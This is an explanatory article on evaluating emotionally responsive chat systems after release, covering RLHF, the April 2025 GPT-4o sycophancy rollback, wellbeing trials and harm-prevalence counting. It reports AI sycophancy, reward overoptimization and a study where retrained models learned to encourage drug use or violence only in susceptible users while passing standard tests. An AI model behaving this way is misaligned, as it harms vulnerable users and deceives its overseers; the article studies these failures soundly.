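# Continuous evaluation of emotionally responsive AI chat systems after release

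## How emotionally responsive chat systems learn from users, and why tests before release are not enough

An affect-responsive agent is a chat system that infers a user's emotional state and changes its replies accordingly. Companion apps such as Replika are built to do this. General assistants such as ChatGPT do it too, because people bring them personal problems as well as work. A language model, the chat model, writes the replies, and the operator keeps retraining it after release, partly on how users react. The system people talk to in June may therefore differ from the one tested in March. Continuous evaluation means measuring such a system repeatedly while people are using it, so that the operator notices when an update, or the gradual effect of feedback, has made it worse for them.

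Suppose a user tells a chat system that her sister has ignored her messages for a week and that she is thinking of cutting her off for good. The system infers from her wording that she is hurt and angry. It replies in short, warm sentences instead of its usual bullet points, draws on a stored note about a quarrel in March, and tells her that walking away would be an act of self-respect. She gives the reply a thumbs-up. The system logs the rating, and the next round of training makes similar replies slightly more likely.

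Nobody recorded what happened with the sister. How the user is doing some weeks later is an outcome, which is what the operator ultimately cares about. The thumbs-up is a proxy, an easily collected measure used in place of the outcome. The two often agree, but they differ when the pleasant reply is not the useful one, which is common in conversations about feelings. Training on the proxy can then produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user against the evidence or the user's interests.

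### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model that year. OpenAI still followed the outline of this method in 2025. In the first, supervised step, about 40 contractors wrote good replies to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies.

Writing replies is slow, so the next step asks people only to compare. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. On those pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that scores replies as people would: it takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such scores into the probability that a person prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$:

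$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

This is the logistic function of the score difference. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training reduces the penalty $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability assigned to the reply that people preferred. The penalty is 0.31 when the reward model scores that reply one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower. The formula uses only the gap, so a single score, such as 4.2, can't be interpreted on its own.

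People's judgments of which reply is better are a noisy standard. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred reply 69.6% of the time.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The chat model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to favor replies that scored well. The InstructGPT team subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgment, and a chat model trained hard enough to raise its score will eventually produce replies that score well for the wrong reasons.

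Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this goes. They replaced the human raters with one large "gold" reward model, so that they had a true score at every step, and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. As they optimized harder against a proxy, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. In best-of-$n$ sampling, where the system drafts $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

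$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the reward score after true quality has stopped rising.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the operator allows. Where data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12%. These experiments also had a gold score to check against, but an operator working from live feedback has none and may not notice when the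 peak has passed.

The operator then runs offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts before release, and a small A/B test, which compares the trained candidate with another version on randomly assigned users. If the results look good, everyone gets the new version, and their conversations with it, called live traffic, supply the feedback for another round. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the reward-model and reinforcement steps can be repeated continuously, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, presents repeated refinement of the reward model as an ordinary option.

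### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, since its launch in May 2024. The April 2025 update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

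The offline evaluations generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. No release test tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance (attachment to the system at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing), but their work was not yet part of the release process.

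Users in the A/B test liked the new version, which staff called HH. They were also more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. The staff who tested candidate versions by talking to them before launch were less happy, though accounts of their concerns differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the behavior "felt" slightly off but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, management gave more weight to the favorable A/B results than to staff's sense that something was off.

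The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI also acknowledged more serious problems, including that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours.

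In the rollback, OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, even though Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in math, science and coding. The company was also not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not see how many of them were disturbing.

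In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among default personalities. The longer account of 2 May made commitments about process:

- OpenAI would treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.
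- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its offline tests and A/B tests generally.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision, and some releases would have an opt-in "alpha" phase for volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates and publish their known limitations.

The first commitment matters most because it changes the rule OpenAI used to make the decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage and thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That seems right but incomplete. Testers will sometimes be wrong, and their feeling that something is off is hard to act on when nobody has measured it.

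### How far user feedback was to blame

The obvious explanation for flattery in chat models is that users reward it and training then gives them more of it. Part of this explanation is well supported. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors replies with higher rewards. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the overoptimization curve.) As a hypothetical example, suppose a chat model endorses a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its replies, and a reward model scores every endorsement half a point above every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap is a mild preference of 62% to 38%. With $\beta = 1$, one round of training multiplies the odds of endorsement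 by 1.65, raising the share of endorsements from 20% to 29%. Two more rounds with the same gap, each starting from the latest model, raise it to 40% and then 53%.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three public collections of human comparisons and found a modest preference for agreement. The share of pairs in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right. However, one result bears directly on emotionally responsive systems. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, the gap rose to 23.4 points for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. The corresponding gap was slightly negative in a collection built with annotators from five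 countries to study diverse values. A thumbs-up from someone in the middle of a family quarrel is probably closer to a Chatbot Arena vote, though neither collection consists of such clicks.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares checkpoints from each training stage of three openly documented model families. It traces most sycophancy to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, with preference training playing a secondary role.

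that this conflicts with the amplification result. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the shift at a given prompt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model endorses the mistaken belief before reinforcement learning starts. If $p$ is zero, training has nothing to amplify. Earlier stages can supply the tendency and the reward can then enlarge or shrink it.

Chat systems can also learn from users through memory, which requires no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models were to user profiles and do not estimate how often inappropriate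 agreement occurs in real use. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What three instruments could have caught

OpenAI lacked a sycophancy evaluation like the one Anthropic had built in 2022. Such a test would quite possibly have stopped HH, but the next fault may not resemble the last. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user would reward that. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. The retrained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.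 The simulated users' background text hinted at who was gullible or overdependent, which probably made the targeting easier than it would be with real users.

**A dashboard over time** tracks chosen measures in live traffic by model version and by cohort, a group of users followed together. OpenAI was watching usage and feedback in April, but HH had already looked better on those measures. By counting sycophantic replies directly, OpenAI could have compared HH with the old version during the A/B test. Counts going back to March might also have shown that GG was a poor version to return to. Anthropic has since published a count of this kind for conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. As Willison quotes it, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An overall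 rate can hide a large change in one topic. If relationships made up a tenth of the traffic and their rate rose from 25% to 35%, the overall figure would rise by only one point.

A dashboard reveals a fault only after it has affected users, and it does not explain the cause. It also misses what happens outside the chat, such as a user's estrangement from a sister. Harm to small groups can be hard to see in the overall figures. If a version harms half of a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users, and nobody else, the dashboard shows harm to only 1% of users.

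**A red-team harness** is software that runs adversarial test conversations against each model version and grades them. It could have caught the problem with HH before any user did, since the soggy cereal cafe example could be used almost unchanged as a test. It would also have needed stored user profiles to detect the effect of memory. OpenAI later reported results from tests of this kind. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article in the Hungarian trade press, sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, and early measurements in real use showed drops of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

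A test harness misses whatever its designers did not think to simulate. It also cannot measure how many users run into a fault, or what weeks of daily conversation do to someone. And a better score does not necessarily mean a better model. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training, the models did better on safety evaluations, but most of the harmful behavior remained.

**A reward-model audit** examines the training signal itself. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then compared their average scores from public reward models. Endorsement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The comparison also predicted the effect of optimization. Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts increased sycophancy on prompts where endorsement scored higher and reduced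 it on the others. OpenAI could have run this comparison on its combined reward, with and without the thumbs signal, before training HH. Checking each signal separately would not have been enough, because the suspected fault lay in their combination. The method is harder to apply to the woman and her sister, because there is no reference answer to establish which reply is the correction.

An audit of the reward cannot detect sycophancy that comes from earlier training or from memory. It can also miss a fault in the reward itself. A reward model that predicted thumbs-up clicks perfectly would have scored HH highly, because users did like HH. To find the fault, the operator has to compare the reward with a measure other than users' immediate approval, collected beforehand.

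## Choosing the outcomes to track

The answer an operator gets depends on how long it waits before asking. The woman whose sister had gone silent gave her thumbs-up within seconds. She might well have reported feeling better if the app had asked about her mood as she closed the conversation. A month later she might be lonelier, with one fewer relative to call. All three answers could be honest. The operator has to choose when to ask before any results come in, because a team that has already seen the numbers will be tempted to favor whichever measure came out well.

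### What an operator can measure at each time scale

Single replies are the easiest to measure. Users can rate them, and a grader (a person or model that labels text against a written standard) can check whether a reply shows understanding, endorses a claim without good reason, or leaves the decision with the user. These checks can cover thousands of replies a day, but they measure the system's conduct and provide little information about the user. A user's feeling of being understood is also a poor guide to whether the system understood. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of PAIR, a companion agent that estimates a person's emotional state from their account of an event and then guides them through a short conversation. Users' ratings of how well PAIR understood them had almost no relation to the size of its errors,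 with correlations between −0.01 and 0.10. Users never saw the numerical estimates, so they judged PAIR by whether it asked sensible questions and acknowledged the feeling before giving advice.

The natural measure for a whole conversation is the user's mood before and after it. PAIR's users rated how pleasant, how activated and how much in control they felt, each on a nine-point scale. PAIR's results suggest that operators need these ratings even when the agent infers mood itself. Its initial estimates correlated 0.67 with users' own ratings of pleasantness but only 0.24 with their ratings of activation. After the guided conversation, its activation estimates were on average 1.1 points too low, compared with 0.1 beforehand. An operator relying on these estimates would have concluded that PAIR calmed users, lowering their activation by about 0.6 points, whereas users reported a rise of 0.3.

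To track outcomes over weeks, an operator can give users validated questionnaires, whose wording and scoring researchers have already tested on large groups, and ask about their lives outside the chat. This is slow and requires consent, and many people stop answering.

### Four questionnaires

Four short questionnaires, with 23 questions in total, cover general wellbeing, depression and anxiety, loneliness, and social ties. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used all four before and after participants had a month of conversations with an AI system.

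| Questionnaire | What it asks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 (wellbeing) | How often in the past two weeks the person felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and found daily life interesting | Five answers from 0 to 5, added and multiplied by 4. Range 0–100, higher is better |
| PHQ-GAD-4, also called PHQ-4 (depression and anxiety) | How often in the past two weeks low mood, loss of interest, nervousness or uncontrollable worry bothered the person | Four answers from 0 to 3, added. Range 0–12, higher is worse |
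| UCLA-8 (loneliness) | How often the person lacks companionship, feels left out or isolated, or has no one to turn to | Eight answers from 1 to 4, with two positively worded items reversed, then added. Range 8–32, higher is worse |
| Lubben-6 (social ties) | How many relatives, and how many friends, the person hears from monthly, can confide in and can call on for help | Six answers from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more), added. Range 0–30, higher is better |

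Someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 on WHO-5 has a total of 13 and a score of 52. Clinicians commonly treat a score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression, and by convention a change of 10 points matters for an individual. A PHQ-4 total of 6 or more indicates at least moderate distress. A Lubben-6 score below 12 suggests a risk of isolation, though that threshold comes from work with older adults. UCLA-8 has no agreed cutoff. Some researchers report the average answer on a scale instead of the total, so a UCLA-8 result of 2.2 in one paper is the same as 17.6 in another.

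WHO-5 and PHQ-4 cover the previous two weeks, so responses collected weekly overlap by a week. Lubben-6 scores are based on the number of people in a user's social network and change slowly. A user who still has four close friends but now sees them half as often may get the same score. None of these scales includes questions about AI, so an operator also needs to ask about reliance on the system.

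### Where the time scales disagree

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the clearest evidence that outcomes differ across time scales, because the researchers controlled how the AI system behaved. They altered Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that can be added or subtracted to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which meant claiming to have feelings and experiences, disclosing things about itself and showing signs of personal investment in the user. The researchers set the trait at five strengths from −1 to +1 and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults among them. Participants talked with their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own emotional lives or about UK policy, and 1,820 completed the trial.

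The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Emotional health mainly combines answers about wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and social health mainly combines those about loneliness and social ties. Both are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread.

| When asked | Measure | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
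| After each conversation | How engaging the AI was, 0–100 | +7.4 (5.4 to 9.5) |
| After each conversation | How helpful it was, 0–100 | +0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) |
| After each conversation | Positive mood, in percentage points | +2.5 (1.4 to 3.7) |
| After four weeks | Intention to seek AI companionship, 0–100 | +5.8 (3.2 to 8.5) |
| After four weeks | Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| After four weeks | Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

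Warmth made the conversations more enjoyable but left people no better off. The relationship-seeking versions' lead on engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. An A/B test that stopped after a few days would have recorded a lead close to 11 points.

As a measure of attachment, participants rated each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Relationship-seeking versions raised this sadness by 6 points. It also grew over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated one additional person with this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The evidence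 for that estimate is fairly thin (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test), but an operator can use this sort of number to set a limit on harm.

People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, this difference would be about one point. The researchers think it more likely that the emotional group missed a benefit than that the conversations harmed them, because the policy group had better emotional health than a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, while the emotional group did not. This comparison is weak because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. The main result is strong evidence about ordinary adults in short, paid and supervised sessions, but it does not show how hours of nightly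 use affect someone who is already struggling.

The other large study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found its warning signs among heavy users. It combined an analysis of over 3 million ChatGPT conversations with a survey of some 4,000 users and a 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. It assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialized less. Among the tenth who used ChatGPT most, socializing fell and emotional dependence rose.

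The first analysis adjusted for how long each person used the system and suggested that voice had helped people somewhat. That adjustment is risky because the assigned version can itself change how long people talk, so comparing only people with equal usage can undo the balance that random assignment created. The revised report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of any assigned condition. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes whichever version they had.

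A link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. A survey that followed more than 2,000 people for a year, reported by 404 Media, also found this link. Research by Folk and Dunn in 2026 suggests that low social connectedness can predict later reliance on AI companions. The OpenAI and MIT trial has two limitations that matter to anyone copying it. Everyone in it used ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot contributed to the average fall in loneliness. The researchers also first measured dependence at the end of week one, after any early attachment would have formed.

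A suitable comparison group can change the conclusion. A University of British Columbia trial assigned 296 first-semester students to text a random fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted a person reported lower loneliness afterward, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

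The choice of reliance questions matters as much. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week Microsoft study, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use a commercial chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Agreement with the statement "I feel attached to" the assistant rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The difference of 33 percentage points is very uncertain (2 to 64), and the percentages are large partly because people started low. Perceived empathy and satisfaction also rose more among the active users. Scores on a questionnaire about problematic dependence, which covers problems such as loss of control and withdrawal, showed no clear difference (−0.7 points, with an interval from −11.7 to 10.3). But at the end, active users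 were more likely than the others to call AI a primary source of emotional support, averaging 2.5 against 1.5 on a five-point agreement scale. An operator tracking only the dependence questionnaire would have missed this. The study lost a quarter of its participants, and the active group had started out less satisfied with AI, which left it more room to rise.

In PAIR's 14-day deployment, 19 people completed 1,093 sessions. The pleasantness of their mood rose by half a point per session on average, and their ratings of helpfulness rose from 4.9 to 5.1 out of 7 between the first week and the second. Pleasantness rose by 1.3 points when people started in a low mood but fell slightly when they started in a high one. Both low and high moods tend to moderate on their own, and without a control group Quan and colleagues could not separate this from an effect of PAIR. They also did not measure wellbeing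 before and after the 14 days. They cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials of AI support that found short-term relief of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so they could have missed a lasting benefit.

### A fourth horizon

All of these measurements apply only while the system is available. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging emotional chat systems on four horizons: response, conversation, longitudinal and termination. It argues that support should preserve users' own capacity to regulate emotions, cope, make decisions and stay connected to other people. None of the 91 papers it reviewed measured these capacities or followed users over time, and 57 of the 60 that built or evaluated systems aimed at relief. The review covered only titles and abstracts, so it may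 have missed some secondary measurements.

The response score is a weighted average of five qualities: attunement to the user's feelings, well-grounded support, validation without sycophancy, respect for boundaries and respect for the user's autonomy. The conversation score is the change in the user's sense of agency and readiness to cope from before the session to after it.

The longitudinal score is the sum of the user's average capability across all sessions and the gap between how the user is doing and how people with the same starting point and recent stresses usually do. Suppose a user loses her job, and people in her position typically fall to 50 on some capability index. If she is at 56, her gap is +6, even though she may be worse off than last month. The gap is the more useful part because, if the score used only average capability, an app would score higher for attracting people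 who were already doing well.

The termination score covers what happens when a version, a persona or the whole service ends. It falls when users are distressed by the separation or go through "fixing cycles", in which they keep trying to get the old companion back, and rises when they find support elsewhere. Endings can come sooner than expected in a continually retrained system, because a rollback also ends a version that some users will have grown attached to. Warning users in advance appears to soften the loss, but an operator withdrawing a harmful update often can't wait.

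Wang and colleagues add three limits that a system should respect however well it scores. Dependency is the share of difficult moments that the user takes to the system:

$$\text{Dep} = \frac{N_{\text{system}}}{N_{\text{system}} + N_{\text{alone}} + N_{\text{people}}}$$

One outcome is the share of upsetting moments that a user brings to the app. If a user brings 12 to the app in a fortnight, handles 5 alone and takes 3 to friends, the share is 12/20, or 60%. Autonomy is the share of value-laden decisions in which the user freely wanted the advice, set the goal and weighed the answer before acting. All three conditions must hold, so a decision doesn't count if the user asked for advice and then followed it without thinking. Connectedness is the change in the user's sense of social connection since the start.

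The paper offers no data from a running system and leaves the thresholds for each operator to set. It includes a formula that adds the four horizons into one weighted total, but it recommends reporting them separately. That advice is sound because, in a single total, a large gain in pleasant replies could cancel out a small loss of friends.

### Whether wellbeing should be the target

Measuring wellbeing raises the question of whether an operator should aim to improve it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every provider should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply is reasonable on its own, but over several weeks the replies can delay an honest look at the relationship. Ratings of individual replies would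 not detect this delay.

The opposing view is that users' preferences should decide. People know their own lives, and training on what they prefer has produced assistants that are easy to use and rarely preachy. An assistant built around a theory of what is good for its users could be intrusive, and could drive away people who wanted only a sympathetic listener. Long-term outcomes are also noisy, and collecting them means repeatedly asking people for intimate information. Anderson and colleagues answer that the ordinary mode can stay as it is, that follow-up should be voluntary and minimal, and that the current alternative is to optimize for engagement, which also shapes people's lives, but nobody checks how.

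Paternalism is the harder objection. Any definition of wellbeing reflects contested values, and a system that pushes back "for your own good" can become coercive. The proposed safeguards let users choose the system's role (a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator or a coach), give them a short reason whenever it disagrees, and allow them to overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that these safeguards don't entirely remove the problem, since defaults and labels also steer people.

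Part of the dispute disappears once evaluators specify when they measure satisfaction. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' own ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell over time. Asking the woman a month later whether she is glad she took the advice about her sister respects her judgment at least as much as counting her thumbs-up does. Checking that an update hasn't made people lonelier or more depressed also requires far fewer assumptions about what makes a good life than training a system to maximize wellbeing does. The check has to cover the ordinary mode, because a bad update can still harm users who never choose a wellbeing mode.

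People still disagree about how to respond when a user calls his AI companion the best thing in his life but sees less and less of his friends. If he chose this knowingly, a falling Lubben-6 score is a reason to ask him about it openly, but it doesn't justify quietly retraining the system to discourage him from using it.

Whichever side an operator takes, it should keep its main wellbeing measure out of training. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-up answers for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. Even then, a chat model trained on survey answers may learn to cheer people up just before they fill in the survey.

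### A measurement plan for an invented app

The operator of Wren, a hypothetical companion app, wants to know whether a new version, B, is worse for users than the current one, A. It invites a random sample of adult users to join a wellbeing study and randomly assigns those who agree to A or B for 12 weeks. The main decision comes at week four.

The primary outcome is the WHO-5 score at week four, adjusted for the starting score. The operator sets the smallest change that would matter at an average of 2 points. The average would fall by that much if one user in five dropped by 10 points, the conventional threshold for an individual, and everyone else's score stayed the same. The choice of 2 points is a value judgment, and the operator of an app for recently bereaved people might choose 1 point.

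The choice of outcome determines how many participants the study needs. Suppose WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which falls to 16 after adjusting for starting scores. Wren then needs about 1,000 completed surveys per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference at the 5% significance level. If half the participants finish, it has to enroll about 2,000 per version. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many.

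Wren also sets its harm measures in advance:

- **Marked decline:** the share of users whose WHO-5 score falls by 10 points or more.
- **Distress:** the share with a PHQ-4 total of 6 or higher. The app shows these users where to find human help immediately, whichever version they have.
- **Isolation:** average changes in UCLA-8 and Lubben-6.
- **Reliance:** the share of difficult moments taken to the app, and sadness when conversations end.

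Wren tolerates at most 4 more users in every 100 showing marked decline under version B than under A, which is close to the one in 23 from the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The study is less sensitive to differences in marked decline than to differences in the average. If 21% of users declined under A and 25% under B, 1,000 surveys per version would detect the difference only a little more than half the time. Wren should therefore not treat a nonsignificant result as proof of safety.

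The proxies are thumbs-up ratings, mood before and after a conversation, and graders' scores for sycophancy. Wren also records time spent in the app, but counts it as neither a benefit nor a harm.

| When | What Wren asks |
|---|---|
| Before the first conversation with the assigned version | All 23 questions, plus the reliance questions |
| At one conversation in ten, chosen at random | Mood before and after |
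| End of weeks 1, 2 and 3 | The reliance questions only |
| End of week 4 | All 23 questions, the reliance questions, and whether the user is glad of the advice they took |
| End of week 12 | The week-four survey again |
| One week after any version is withdrawn | Distress at the change, attempts to get the old version back, and other sources of support |

Wren sends the later surveys by email so that people who have deleted the app can answer. If version B upset some users and they left, a survey inside the app would reach only those who stayed, and B's average wellbeing could appear to rise. If 50% of version A's participants answer at week four but only 40% of version B's do, Wren investigates that gap before it trusts any comparison of scores.

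## Counting rare signs of harm in live conversations

Wren's survey will miss the rarest kinds of harm. If 7 users in every 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, 2,000 completed surveys will include one or two of them, and someone in that state may well not fill in a questionnaire. Complaints won't make up for this. At Pinterest, counts of views of rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). To find out how common a rare sign is, an operator has to look for it in live traffic and measure its prevalence, the share of users or messages that show it in a given period.

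### OpenAI's figures and later ones

The best-known counts for a chat system come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which appeared on 27 October 2025.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
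| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the figures would count them more than once.

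The user rate measures how widespread a sign is, and the message rate measures its share of all messages. If the average user sends 50 messages a week, 0.01% of messages is one message for every 200 users. Since 0.07% of users is about one user in 1,400, each affected user sent about seven such messages on average. This calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures because their message count uses a broader definition than their user count.

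OpenAI called these figures initial estimates. It warned that they might change significantly as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable. The announcement gives no margins of error and no error rates for the counting system, so the figures are hard for outsiders to check.

Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. Its first report on teenage users, in October 2026, instead covered how much time they spent on ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch.

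Anthropic has published newer counts, but they measure how often Claude could distort a user's thinking or actions. The Decoder reported that Anthropic found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations (0.08%), value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and actions in 1 in 6,000. Claude might distort a user's view of reality by confirming, without asking anything further, that their partner is manipulative. These rates are per conversation and depend on what Claude wrote as well as on the user's state, so they can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude has more users in trouble.

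### Defining a sign and labeling examples

OpenAI first maps the possible harms and starts measuring them. It then has outside mental health experts review its definitions, which it calls taxonomies. Each taxonomy describes in detail what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and shouldn't reply. After the review, the company changes the model or the product and measures again.

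Suppose Wren is working with two clinicians to write its taxonomy for emotional reliance. A user who writes "you're easier to talk to than my sister" has said something common and probably harmless. A user who mentions three times in two weeks that she canceled plans to stay in and talk to the app is more likely to be emotionally reliant on it. Wren has to decide how many occasions, over what period, count as reliance, and how to treat fiction, jokes and questions asked on a friend's behalf.

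The clinicians then label the same sample of conversations without seeing each other's answers, and Wren rewrites the definitions that they applied differently. Some disagreement will remain. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed 71–77% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors did. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who each approve 70% of replies at random will agree on 58% of them. Those clinicians were also rating whether a reply was desirable, and OpenAI has not said how often clinicians agreed that a user was showing signs of psychosis or reliance, which is the judgment needed to estimate prevalence.

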